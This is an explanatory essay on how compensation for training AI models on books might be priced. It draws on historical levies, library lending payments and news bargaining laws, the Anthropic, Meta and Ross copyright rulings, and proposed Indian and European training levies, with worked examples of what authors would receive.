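In the early 1950s, German firms began selling tape recorders that let people record music from the radio instead of buying it. Bernt Hugenholtz, in a chapter of Sherman and Wiseman's *Copyright and the Challenge of the New* (2012), describes how GEMA, the collecting society for composers, tried to license the owners one by one. By the mid-1960s, Germans had bought about three million recorders, but only about 5,000 owners had taken the licence. At 10 marks a year each, those licences brought in 50,000 marks out of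 a possible 30 million.

GEMA won its main lawsuit in 1955, when Germany's Federal Supreme Court ruled that home taping was not exempt from copyright. But GEMA could not know what people recorded at home, so it asked the court to make manufacturers collect buyers' names. The court refused in 1964 because the constitution protects the privacy of the home, and suggested that manufacturers could pay a lump sum instead.

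Parliament adopted that idea in 1965. It legalised home taping and put a levy on recorders, which manufacturers and importers paid to a collecting society. The two sides negotiated the amount, which could not exceed 5 per cent of the factory price. The levy raised about 4 million marks in its first year and six times as much by 1978.

The levy applied to the machine because nobody could observe the copying, so people who recorded only birdsong or dictation paid too. Its size depended on the machine's price, not on how much music the owner copied. The levy could be up to 20 marks on a recorder with a factory price of 400 marks, but no more than 4 marks on a cassette recorder priced at 80. As recorders became cheaper, Germany extended the levy to blank tapes in 1985. It later spread to CD burners, memory sticks and some phones, and manufacturers disputed whether it should cover computers. More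 than 40 countries adopted some form of levy. In the European Union, annual income from levies peaked at over €500 million in 2004, then declined as blank media became cheaper and less common.

Critics in the 1950s doubted that taping harmed composers. The German court held that authors have a natural right to be paid for every use of their work, so it did not need proof of harm. A 2001 EU directive instead tied compensation to the harm that copying causes. The same disagreement arises over whether going unpaid for AI training counts as a loss to authors.

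The privacy problem that led to the German levy hardly arises with AI. A small number of companies do the copying on their own computers, and a court can order them to reveal which files they used, though they cannot easily report how much each book contributed to the model. An AI levy would therefore need a different justification from the German one.

### Paying authors for library loans

A library can lend one copy of a book dozens of times, and some of the borrowers might otherwise have bought it. Nordic authors asked governments for compensation in 1919. In 1946 Denmark introduced a public lending right, which pays authors for library loans, and 35 countries had one by 2025, according to the European Writers' Council's *Public lending right introduction* (2025). The United Kingdom passed its law in 1979 after a long campaign by Maureen Duffy and other writers.

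In the UK, neither borrowers nor libraries pay the authors. The government provides a fund, and officials estimate the number of loans from a sample of libraries. Apart from adjustments for the minimum and maximum payments, the calculation is:

rate per loan = money available for authors / estimated loans of registered books

For 2024/25, 24,992 authors and other contributors shared £6.54 million at 12.40p per library loan, an average of about £260 each, according to the UK culture department's *Annual Libraries Report 2025 to 2026* (DCMS, 2026). Running the scheme cost another £0.65 million, or 9 per cent of its budget.

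This rate is only a way of dividing up a fixed sum. A UK government consultation (2022) proposed raising it from 11.26p to 30.53p because loans had fallen and the fund had not changed. The rate dropped to 13.69p the next year, when loans recovered. An author whose books people borrowed equally often in all three years would have seen her payment almost triple and then more than halve, although a loan was presumably worth the same to a reader each year.

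The scheme also limits payments to £6,600 a year, which an author reaches after about 53,000 loans at the current rate. The UK government's *Government response to a consultation on the Public Lending Right rate* (2025) estimated that 206 of 24,275 authors had reached the limit. The cap leaves more for less popular authors, but an average payment of £260 is unlikely to determine whether anyone writes another book. Denmark pays only for books available in Danish, but it is more generous. Figures from the Danish Agency for Culture and Palaces' *Public lending right* imply an average of about 17,000 kroner, or £2,000, per recipient in 2019.

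Public lending right suits the view that training is mostly a spillover. It gives authors some money without discouraging a use that benefits the public. But taxpayers fund it, whereas most proposals for AI would charge the companies that profit. Libraries also record their loans, but nobody has a comparable record of how often a chatbot's answers draw on a particular book.

### Making platforms pay for news

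Newspapers lost much of their advertising to search engines and social networks, which also show headlines and links to news. Australia's 2021 News Media Bargaining Code gave the government power to make a platform negotiate with publishers. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. The government never formally used this power, but the threat led Google and Meta to sign deals with publishers. The deals were worth a reported A$200 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026).

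A platform could avoid paying under the code by carrying no news. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there, and the block was still in place in 2026, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*. Google kept carrying news there and agreed to pay C$100 million a year. In 2024 Meta refused to renew its Australian deals, while Google renewed many of its.

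Meta argues that publishers post their articles voluntarily because they benefit from the exposure, according to OPB's *Australia moves to tax Meta, Google and TikTok to fund newsrooms* (2026). If so, the platform benefits publishers as well as taking some of their advertising, and it is hard to say which side should pay the other.

In August 2026 Australia closed the gap with a charge of 2.5 per cent on the local advertising revenue of large platforms, whether or not they carry news. Platforms can reduce the charge by making deals with at least eight news businesses. Payments to large publishers count at 150 per cent of their value, and payments to smaller outlets count double. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the charge. For example, a platform that earns A$2 billion from advertising in Australia would owe A$50 million, which it could cancel through deals with large publishers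 worth about A$33 million.

The Australian government expects A$200 million to A$250 million a year if platforms make deals and A$350 million to A$400 million if they pay the charge, according to ChannelNews' *Australia passes new law to make tech giants pay for news*. Meta says the law breaches Australia's trade agreement with the United States. The charge no longer depends on the use of news, so a platform can't reduce what it owes by removing articles. The scheme doesn't cover AI developers, even though they train on the same journalism.

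An AI developer could respond to a fee for each book by leaving the books out, much as Meta blocked Canadian publishers' articles. Those publishers lost readers, but an author whose book is left out would lose only the fee, and many authors would be glad to be left out. A developer also couldn't withdraw as quickly as Meta did, because it would have to train a new model to replace the one that had already learned from the books.

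### Music services and YouTube

Around 2000, millions of people began sharing music files for free. Peukert cites studies in which piracy displaced between 3.5 and 64 per cent of sales of music, films or software, and others that found no significant loss or even a gain. Tougher laws in France and Sweden increased sales, but the effect usually disappeared within six months. When authorities shut down one pirate site, others replaced it.

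Music piracy declined only after companies offered a better alternative. iTunes sold single songs cheaply, and services such as Spotify later offered huge catalogues for a monthly fee. Unlicensed music listening has been falling since 2010. Free copies limited what these services could charge, much as cheap used books limit what a developer will pay for a licence.

In 1995 Congress extended the piano-roll licence to digital downloads. An online service in the United States had to negotiate with record companies for the recordings, but could use the underlying songs at the statutory rate. Some transaction costs remained, because each song required its own notice to the copyright owner. This was a heavy burden for services that wanted to offer hundreds of thousands of songs, and in 2004 Peters proposed letting them list many songs in one notice.

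YouTube's users uploaded videos that contained other people's music and film clips. At first, rights holders had to find these videos and ask YouTube to remove them. YouTube then built Content ID, which compares uploads with files that rights holders supply. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video or take a share of its advertising revenue. By 2021, rights holders had made hundreds of millions of claims, chosen the revenue in more than 90 per cent of them, and earned billions of dollars. Peukert notes concerns that such systems leave enforcement to a private company and may favour large rights holders.

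A similar system could detect a chatbot reproducing a novel, but not competition from AI-written books that copy no text. YouTube videos also increased sales and streams of the music they used for most rights holders, which made sharing revenue an easy choice. There is no comparable evidence that AI-written novels help sell the books used in training.

### The Google Books settlement

In 2004 Google began scanning whole libraries so that people could search inside books. It did not ask the owners of books still in copyright, and authors and publishers sued the following year. In 2008 the parties proposed a settlement that would have covered far more than search. Google would pay $125 million, including at least $60 for each book it had already scanned without permission. It could then sell access to out-of-print books and would pass 63 per cent of the revenue to their owners. A new registry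 would find and pay the owners, who would be included in the settlement unless they opted out.

Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011, by which time Google had scanned more than 12 million books. The lawsuit was about scanning and search, but the settlement would also have licensed future sales. It would have bound copyright owners who had never come forward, and he thought Congress, not private parties, should decide what happens to unclaimed books. He also objected that the settlement would give Google a significant advantage over its rivals and reward the company for copying without permission.

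Two years later, Chin ruled that scanning books for search was fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Google therefore did not have to pay authors for a use it had once been willing to settle for $60 a book.

This is the closest precedent to AI training, because one company copied millions of books before asking permission. But Google Books shows only short extracts and, unlike most chatbot answers, sends readers to the book. The $60 is also a fiftieth of what Anthropic is paying for each pirated book. If a class settlement gave one AI developer the right to train on books in future, rival developers and authors who took no part in the case could raise the same objections Chin accepted.

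### What decided who set the price

The table compares the conditions under which these prices came about with those for training on books.

| Use | Owners | Can anyone count the use? | Can the payer do without the works? | Who set the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls | Many | Yes | No | Congress |
| Home taping | Many | No | Only in part | Negotiators, under a legal cap |
| Library loans | Many | Yes, from samples | No | Government, through its budget |
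| News on platforms | Many, some large | In part | Yes | Negotiators, under legal pressure |
| Music streaming | Many, but a few labels hold most hits | Yes | No | Mostly labels and services |
| Training on books | Very many | Copies yes, contribution no | Any one book, yes | Unsettled |

Private deals worked best where a few sellers controlled most of what customers wanted. A music service could open with licences from a handful of record companies, whereas Google would have needed to find the owners of millions of books. The largest publishers could similarly license recent books, but not self-published novels or books whose old contracts leave it unclear who holds the rights.

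Payment could be linked to use where use could be counted. Spotify knows how often its customers play a song, and a roll maker knew how many rolls it sold. Where nobody could count, as with home taping, the law charged for something else, and payments tracked use less closely. Even where counting was easy, none of the statutory rates was a Pigouvian charge, because none came from an estimate of what creators had lost. The two-cent rate was a political compromise, the British rate depends on the size of a fund, and the Australian government expects its new law to yield about as much as the earlier deals did.

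Bargaining power depended on who could do without a deal. Spotify had to reach one because it has nothing to sell without music, while Meta could refuse because its product was still popular without news. An AI developer facing a single author is in Meta's position, because one missing novel makes almost no difference to a model. If all authors and publishers bargained together, the developer would be closer to Spotify's position, though it could still train on other text at greater expense. Record companies also had a legal right to refuse any service that didn't pay. American authors currently lack that right against a developer that buys and scans their books.

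## What price have the courts put on training with books?

An author who cannot make an AI firm negotiate can still sue it. If she wins, the firm has to pay damages, which put a price on the copying after it has happened. The fishery could sue the dye works in the same way. If the works owes $30 in damages for each batch, it will count that cost before making one, much as it would a Pigouvian charge.

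This works only if the injured party sues and wins. Suppose the fishery can prove its case half the time. The works then expects to pay $15 a batch, which brings its cost to $75, so it makes the third batch and sells it for $80. To correct this, the court would have to award $60 each time the fishery wins.

US copyright law allows awards above the owner's actual loss. Owners who registered their copyright early enough can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

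### What Anthropic paid for

Johnson's case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, has produced the highest price so far. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on training and on the library of pirated books, and held that training was fair use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, he called it "quintessentially transformative", meaning it put the books to a new purpose, and compared it to an aspiring writer reading and memorising many books. The authors' expressive writing counted in their favour, but Alsup thought it reasonable to copy whole books for this purpose, since no reader saw the copies.

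On market harm, Alsup held that the copies used for training would not displace demand for the authors' books. The authors warned that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well could have the same result, and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

The pirated library failed on all four factors. Anthropic could have bought the books, and Alsup thought the market for them would collapse if firms could take them because they might later find a transformative use. In a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), he went further and called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if a firm trains on the copies immediately and then discards them. He didn't have to rely on that view, because Anthropic had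 kept pirated books that it never intended to train on again. Bruni points out that, oddly, this reasoning might have left Anthropic better off if it had trained on every book it pirated.

Anthropic then faced a trial over how much it owed. The claims covered about 482,000 titles, so the minimum award of $750 each would have totaled about $360 million, and the maximum more than $72 billion. The company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a title before lawyers' fees. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files.

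Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million files, but many were duplicates, and the settlement covers only books with a standard identifying number and a timely US copyright registration. An author who never registered gets nothing, even though Anthropic copied her book too. The author and publisher of a trade book split the payment equally by default, so a typical author receives less than $1,550.

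In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, storage and use of the listed titles, including for training. They kept any claims about Claude's output, and Anthropic got no licence for future training. The settlement therefore avoids one of Judge Chin's main objections to the Google Books deal, that it would have licensed future sales.

The settlement paid for piracy, although the release mentions training. An owner gets the same amount whether or not Anthropic trained on the pirated copy, and gets nothing for books that Anthropic bought, scanned and trained on. The largest payment in the history of AI and copyright was therefore for the act that costs an individual author least, since a pirated copy replaces at most one sale. If the author would have earned $3 from that sale, the settlement pays about a thousand times her loss. This strongly deters piracy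 but gives a firm no reason to limit output that competes with her books.

Mills reports that later lawsuits already cite the payment per title as a benchmark for damages. That benchmark is reasonable for other pirated books, but not for books that a developer bought. How a firm got its data is also at issue in a suit that Canadian news publishers filed against Anthropic in October 2026. They allege that Anthropic copied their websites in breach of the sites' terms of service and bypassed technical barriers.

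### Why Meta won

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Thirteen authors, mostly well-known novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria ruled for Meta, although he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances.

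Meta at first wanted to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But the rights to license books for training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers, and no organisation could license those rights collectively. Meta gave up on licensing after it found that most of the same books were available from Library Genesis.

The authors relied on two arguments that Chhabria called "clear losers". They argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Llama could not reproduce enough of the books to matter. Chhabria thought the authors might have won by arguing that Llama would flood the market with similar books, but they barely raised this and offered no evidence for it, while Meta presented evidence that its copying did no harm. The ruling applies only to those thirteen authors,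 and Chhabria stressed that it does not make Meta's training lawful in general.

He was unimpressed by the claim that having to pay would halt AI development. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. He wrote that if books are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. He also noted that a company that loses on fair use can often continue if it pays the copyright owner for a licence. In that case the two sides negotiate a price, and the ruling gives the author more bargaining power because she could otherwise go back to court.

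Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about piracy. He treated downloading as a step towards training and judged it by that purpose. A developer could therefore pay $3,100 for a pirated file under Alsup's reasoning and nothing for the same file under Chhabria's.

### Market dilution as a legal version of the externality claim

The authors neglected the market dilution argument. Courts usually look for harm from copies that replace the original, but Chhabria wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution". He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a chatbot can produce countless books in a fraction of the time it would take to write them.

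He expected the harm to vary with how well known a book or author was. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies might not. AI-written mysteries would hardly affect Agatha Christie's sales, but they could stop the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to keep writing. His reasoning is close to the economic argument that lost sales become a social loss when they stop an author from writing. It also suggests that the thirteen plaintiffs, most of them famous, were poorly placed to prove dilution.

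The US Copyright Office had endorsed the theory in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on training. It argued mainly from the text of the statute, which requires courts to consider the effect of a use on the market for a work but does not require that the effect come from a copy. The Office thought the speed and scale of AI output created a serious risk of dilution, though it acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. Courts do not have to follow the report.

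A successful dilution claim would not necessarily establish a negative externality in the full sense. The economic question is how much more harm a model does because it trained on books. Bruni describes a 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon in which writers with graduate training and AI models imitated the styles of famous authors in short passages. When the models had only a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained a model further on all of an author's books, both experts and ordinary readers preferred the AI passages. Training on books can therefore make a model a better competitor. But the experiment measured preferences for short passages, not sales of novels, and it involved extra training on one author, which most chatbots do not get.

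Courts also have some room to consider the value that readers get from AI output, because the fourth factor lets them weigh the public benefits of a use. Chhabria thought Llama's ability to help people create new works counted slightly in Meta's favour.

Future plaintiffs will have better evidence than those thirteen authors had, and could cite Chakrabarty and colleagues' sales figures. Meta or OpenAI could reply with Reimers and Waldfogel's findings on established authors.

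### Objections to market dilution

Edward Lee, a law professor, calls dilution a "new, untested theory" in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*. In a later article that Bruni discusses, he raises two constitutional objections. Congress may give authors exclusive rights in their own works, but a right to object to similar books would in effect give them control over a style or genre. Such a right would also suppress lawful speech, because a court would treat a book that copies nothing as harmful merely for resembling the training data.

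Annemarie Bridy made a similar point when the Copyright Office's report came out, saying that writing one romance novel does not give an author a claim to the market for romance novels. The blog Copyhype quotes her and dismisses this as a straw man. Bruni's more substantial answer is that training begins with exact copies of whole books, whereas a human writer can absorb a style without copying anything. An author could claim dilution only against a firm that had copied her work, so she would not gain control over the genre. But the effect on that firm might be similar, since it could owe damages because of books that are themselves lawful.

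Market harm also has limits as a test of fairness. Authors Alliance's *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* (2026) cites a 1994 case in which the Supreme Court said a parody may lawfully destroy the market for the original. The Court distinguished criticism that suppresses demand from infringement that usurps it. AI-written romance novels fit neither category neatly. Unlike a parody, they satisfy the same demand as the originals, but they need not contain any of the protected text.

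Matthew Sag raises a more practical objection in the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), where he argues that individual rights are a poor fit for the collective harms that people call dilution. He submitted the brief in October 2026 in the litigation against OpenAI, supporting neither side. He accepts that "indirect substitution" may count in some circumstances. Chhabria borrowed that phrase from Sag but rejected his conclusion about market harm.

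Suppose a model trains on 100,000 romance novels, and its output costs one of the novelists $2,000 in sales. If every novel contributed equally to the model's ability, leaving hers out would have saved her about two cents. A court will award her almost nothing if it considers only the harm from copying her book, but she may recover the whole $2,000 if it considers the harm from copying all the novels. A novelist whose first book came out after the training ended has no claim under either approach, however much she loses.

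A class action would let writers whose books were copied add up their losses, but it would not help new writers. The Mass Law Blog suggests that collective or compulsory licensing may address such broad harms better than fair use cases do. The critics are persuasive on this point, even if dilution is a real harm.

### The circular argument about lost fees

Authors can more easily point to the fee that a developer didn't pay. At HarperCollins's price, an author whose book was used to train a model without payment might say that she and her publisher lost $5,000. But the developer owed that fee only if training was not fair use, which is the point in dispute. Courts call this the circularity problem. If every unpaid fee counted as market harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case, because anyone who relies on fair use has not paid.

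Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees for this reason. Courts have long avoided this circularity by counting only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Bruni complains that neither judge looked closely at whether such a market was emerging for books. The judges reasoned that a transformative use needs no licence, so the authors had no licensing market to lose. That reasoning is also circular, because it assumes the use was fair.

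The Copyright Office took a middle position and would count lost fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, but not where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. Sag replies in his brief that firms often buy licences to get access to material or to avoid lawsuits, so these deals do not prove that a market exists for permission to train. He also argues that licensing cannot supply enough text. By his estimate, *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. This argument, like his objection to collective payment, is stronger against licensing the whole web than against licensing books from established publishers.

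Bruni cites the legal scholar Wendy Gordon, who argues that courts can avoid this circularity. In her view, lost licence revenue should count as harm only if it weakens incentives to create or reduces public access to knowledge. A judge would then ask whether the missing fees change which books people write, without first deciding who has the right to those fees. Losing a regular fee might count as harm under this test, but losing a one-off payment for an old book rarely would.

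### How far the Ross ruling reaches

In September 2026, an appeals court accepted a claim about lost training fees in a case that had little to do with books. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court decisions. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival search tool. Its contractor drew on thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write about 25,000 practice questions, each with several passages from court decisions labelled by how well they answered it. Ross trained its tool on these questions and passages.

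The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September. It was the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes for a purpose much like Westlaw's own, and it wanted to replace Westlaw. It compared itself with Westlaw in its advertising, and some law firms switched.

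Mills overstates the ruling by describing it as holding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The appeals court did find, in words that Mills quotes, that a market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing", and that Thomson Reuters already used them to train its own products, but it also relied on the direct competition between the two services. Ross's tool generated no text of its own and only retrieved passages from court decisions, which are free for anyone to use. The trial judge had gone further than the appeals court, saying that harm to a potential market for training data "is enough", according to Sag (2025) in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*.

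The Third Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in California and New York, where most of the major lawsuits over books are. It also put no price on the headnotes, because the appeal concerned only whether 2,243 of them were original and whether Ross's use of them was fair. Ross is bankrupt, so Thomson Reuters may never collect much in damages.

Even so, Madigan (2026) argues that the ruling should worry AI developers in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a post for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The ruling could help authors in two ways. Publishers such as Wiley have already sold training licences, so they can show a market more easily than Thomson Reuters could. Ross's answers also contained no headnotes, so the case supports the idea that a product can harm a work's market without reproducing it. But one rival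 built to replace Westlaw is a much simpler case than millions of AI-written novels. Among books, the closest parallel would be a firm that trains on a publisher's travel guides to sell its own travel guide. A general chatbot trained on the same guides along with many other works has a better defence.

Some authors dislike the decision too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force for headnotes, which often follow a judge's own language closely, but it would rarely matter for a novel.

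### The cases still to come

The next big US decision is likely to come from New York, where a federal court has combined many of the suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include *The New York Times* and authors such as George R.R. Martin and John Grisham. In autumn 2026, the parties were arguing over summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a question without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), a survey from early November, describes the law as still unsettled.

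OpenAI, like Anthropic and Meta, got some of its books from dubious sources. Sag argues in his brief that this matters only if it harmed the market for the books, and that the court should not treat the downloading as an act separate from training. If the judge agrees, authors would lose the argument that won them $1.5 billion from Anthropic, unless they could show that the downloads reduced their sales. If the judge follows Alsup instead, OpenAI could owe a similar amount even if its training was fair. Any decision on dilution would matter more to authors in the long run, because it would also affect developers that buy the books they train on.

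EU law has specific copyright exceptions instead of a general fair use test, so European courts are considering whether the exception for text and data mining covers AI training. In November 2025, a court in Munich held that it did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is now considering *Like Company v. Google*, in which a Hungarian news publisher objects to the way Google's chatbot reproduced its material. A Hungarian court asked whether training involves copying that needs permission, whether the exception covers it, and whether Google is responsible for answers that repeat an article. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026, but it does not bind the judges. If they decide that the exception covers training, developers in the EU can train for free on books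 they have lawful access to unless the owner opts out. If they decide it doesn't, developers will generally need a licence.

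## How would compulsory licences and levies work?

Legislators could set one price for everyone, rather than leaving it to lawsuits in which judges don't always agree. They could use a statutory licence, like the one for piano rolls, or a levy, like Germany's on tape recorders. Most proposals for AI combine the two, charging developers a share of revenue and giving them legal protection in return. The main proposals, none of which is law yet, come from an Indian government committee, the French AI company Mistral, and the European think tank Open Future.

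### India's blanket licence

In April 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade set up a committee on AI and copyright. Most of the technology companies it consulted wanted to train for free, while everyone from the content industry wanted voluntary licensing. The committee's majority rejected both options in *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025). It thought free training would leave creators powerless to seek payment, and that developers could not realistically negotiate with perhaps a billion copyright owners. Nasscom, the technology industry's trade body, dissented and asked for a copyright exception that owners could opt out of.

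Under the plan, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and the owner could not refuse. They could not bypass a paywall, but once they had paid for access they would need no further permission. For a book, buying one copy would presumably be enough.

Once developers began to earn money from a model, they would pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue from it every year. The plan leaves the percentage to a government-appointed committee, which would review it every three years, and anyone affected could challenge it in court. As a precedent, DPIIT cites a case in which Indian radio stations had to pay music owners 2 per cent of their advertising revenue. India's IT ministry wanted to exempt firms with little revenue, but the majority saw no need, since a small firm would owe little anyway.

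A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money. Each developer would fill in a short form about the kinds of works it had used and where it got them. If literary works made up 40 per cent of the training data, 40 per cent of the payment would go to a society for literary works, which would share it among owners who had registered their works.

DPIIT gave up on measuring what each work adds to a model, because no known method does this reliably for large models. A society could instead pay the same amount for every work, or grade works by their general standing. In DPIIT's illustration, the grade depends on web traffic, licensing, citations, awards and social media. The top grade shares 60 per cent of the money, the middle 30 and the bottom 10. Grading would favour books that already do well, although Jia and Nagaraj found that training on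 a book improved a model's accuracy most when the book was obscure.

Firms that have already trained models would also have to pay, so the plan would not protect early copiers from new competitors. But the requirement to access works lawfully would apply only to future training. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, at an Indian law school, objects in its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* that firms could get a licence for models they had trained on pirated books. DPIIT says courts can deal with past conduct under existing law. The Centre replies that courts could hardly find infringement once Parliament had licensed the training retroactively.

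DPIIT accepted comments until 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). It had promised a second paper, on whether copyright protects AI output, at about the same time. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that by October the paper had not appeared and the committee had gone quiet.

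Indian courts have not settled whether training needs permission. A Delhi judge refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. ANI appealed, arguing that Indian law allows only "fair dealing", not American-style fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). If ANI loses and training counts as fair dealing, developers will not need a licence, and Parliament would have to impose the payment despite that defence.

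### Two proposals for Europe

Earlier in 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called in the Financial Times for a levy on every company that sells AI models in Europe, wherever it is based. Mistral suggested a rate of 1 to 1.5 per cent of revenue, according to AFP. The money would go into a central European fund for new cultural work. In return, nobody could sue developers for training on material accessible online. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* quotes Mensch as saying that licensing deals should keep growing "for usage beyond training".

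Mistral has its own reasons for wanting this. The French news site Mediapart had accused it of training on *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. Mistral replied that it respects opt-outs, but that popular works appear online so often that they are hard to exclude completely. A developer with €1 billion of European revenue would pay at most €15 million a year for the protection. Anthropic's settlement was worth almost 90 times that. An author's opt-out would presumably have no force against a developer that had paid the levy.

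Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (10 November 2026) set out a similar idea in more detail. A company that sold access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access. Owners could no longer opt such content out of training. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters would get a fixed share. Open Future, which consulted Mistral among others, has left the percentage and the shares open.

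The proposal builds on Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025), which focuses less on individual creators than on sustaining the whole supply of public information. For the same reason, Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) criticises the Indian plan for paying only rights holders, as does Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*. A model may have learned as much from Wikipedia as from any publisher, but Wikipedia's volunteers would probably receive nothing under the Indian plan.

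| | India | Mistral | Open Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Developers that earn money from a model | Companies that sell AI models in Europe | Companies that sell access to models in the EU |
| **Charged on** | Worldwide revenue | European revenue | EU revenue from model access |
| **Rate** | Not set | 1 to 1.5 per cent | Not set |
| **Legal protection** | Licence to train on all lawfully accessed works | No liability for training on material accessible online | No opt-outs for publicly available content |
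| **Who collects** | A new central body | A European fund | An EU fund |
| **Who receives** | Owners of registered works | Cultural sectors | Creators, rights holders, libraries and similar bodies |

Only the Indian plan clearly covers ordinary books. Of the European proposals, Open Future's excludes anything behind a paywall, which should include most novels on sale. Copyright owners could still license those novels or opt out, but would have no obvious claim on the fund. Mensch's proposal uses the vaguer phrase "accessible online". Read literally, that could include a novel posted on a pirate site, in which case authors would lose claims like the one Anthropic settled.

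### What an author would receive

Suppose AI companies earn €10 billion a year in Europe, pay a levy of 1.5 per cent, and the fund shares the money equally among one million books:

payment per book = (revenue × rate) / number of books = (€10 billion × 0.015) / 1 million = €150

The table assumes that administration takes 10 per cent of the money, close to the proportion the UK spends on running its payments for library loans. Publishers will also want a share, and the table assumes they take half of the rest.

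| | Total | Per book |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | €150 million | €150 |
| After administration | €135 million | €135 |
| Author's half | €67.5 million | €67.50 |

At that rate, an author would need about 32 years to collect what HarperCollins's authors got for a three-year licence. But unlike that deal, the levy would pay her every year without anyone having to choose her book, and the payments would grow with the industry.

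One million works is also a low estimate. Anthropic alone copied millions of books, and musicians, photographers and newspapers would want a share too. With ten million works, the author would get €6.75.

Grading the works would concentrate the money in fewer of them. If 10% of the million books were in DPIIT's top grade and 60% in its bottom grade, a top-grade book would earn €810 a year and a bottom-grade book €22.50, before deducting the publisher's share.

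Few authors would write another book for €67.50 a year. The Cyril Shroff Centre expects payments in India to be too small to encourage new work, and doubts that people would stop writing without the money. It argues that the real threat to authors is AI output that replaces their work, so lawmakers should concentrate on that.

### Working out the revenue

A company that sells only a chatbot can easily report what it earns from it. Earnings from AI are harder to work out when it is one feature of a larger product. Suppose a company sells office software for €20 a month, then adds a chatbot and raises the price to €25. A levy of 1.5 per cent comes to 7.5 cents if it applies to the increase and 37.5 cents if it applies to the whole price. If the company adds the chatbot without raising the price, a levy on the increase comes to nothing. A search engine with AI summaries earns its money from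 advertising, and no one knows how much of that the summaries bring in.

Under Open Future's proposal, the charge would apply only to access to the model. If a software firm buys €1 million of access and uses it to sell €5 million of software, the model's developer pays the charge on the €1 million and the software firm pays no charge. But a company that puts its own model into its own products doesn't buy access, so the law would have to set a price for that use. Open Future seems to have this in mind when it lists the unit of use for "deemed model access" among its unsettled questions.

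Revenue is also a poor measure of whether a firm can afford to pay. A start-up with €100 million of sales and €120 million of costs would still owe €1.5 million. The Cyril Shroff Centre therefore agrees with India's IT ministry that there should be a minimum threshold. Charging a share of profits instead would avoid this problem, but a large developer that spent everything it earned on computing power would owe nothing.

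Firms based abroad also raise a legal difficulty. A country's copyright law covers only copying done in that country, so a developer that trains in California and sells in Mumbai has not copied anything in India. The Centre argues that such a firm wouldn't need the Indian licence or have to pay for it, while a firm that trained in India would. Mistral and Open Future would avoid this by basing the charge on the sale of the model, wherever it was trained. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) similarly proposes to make payment a condition of selling AI in the UK.

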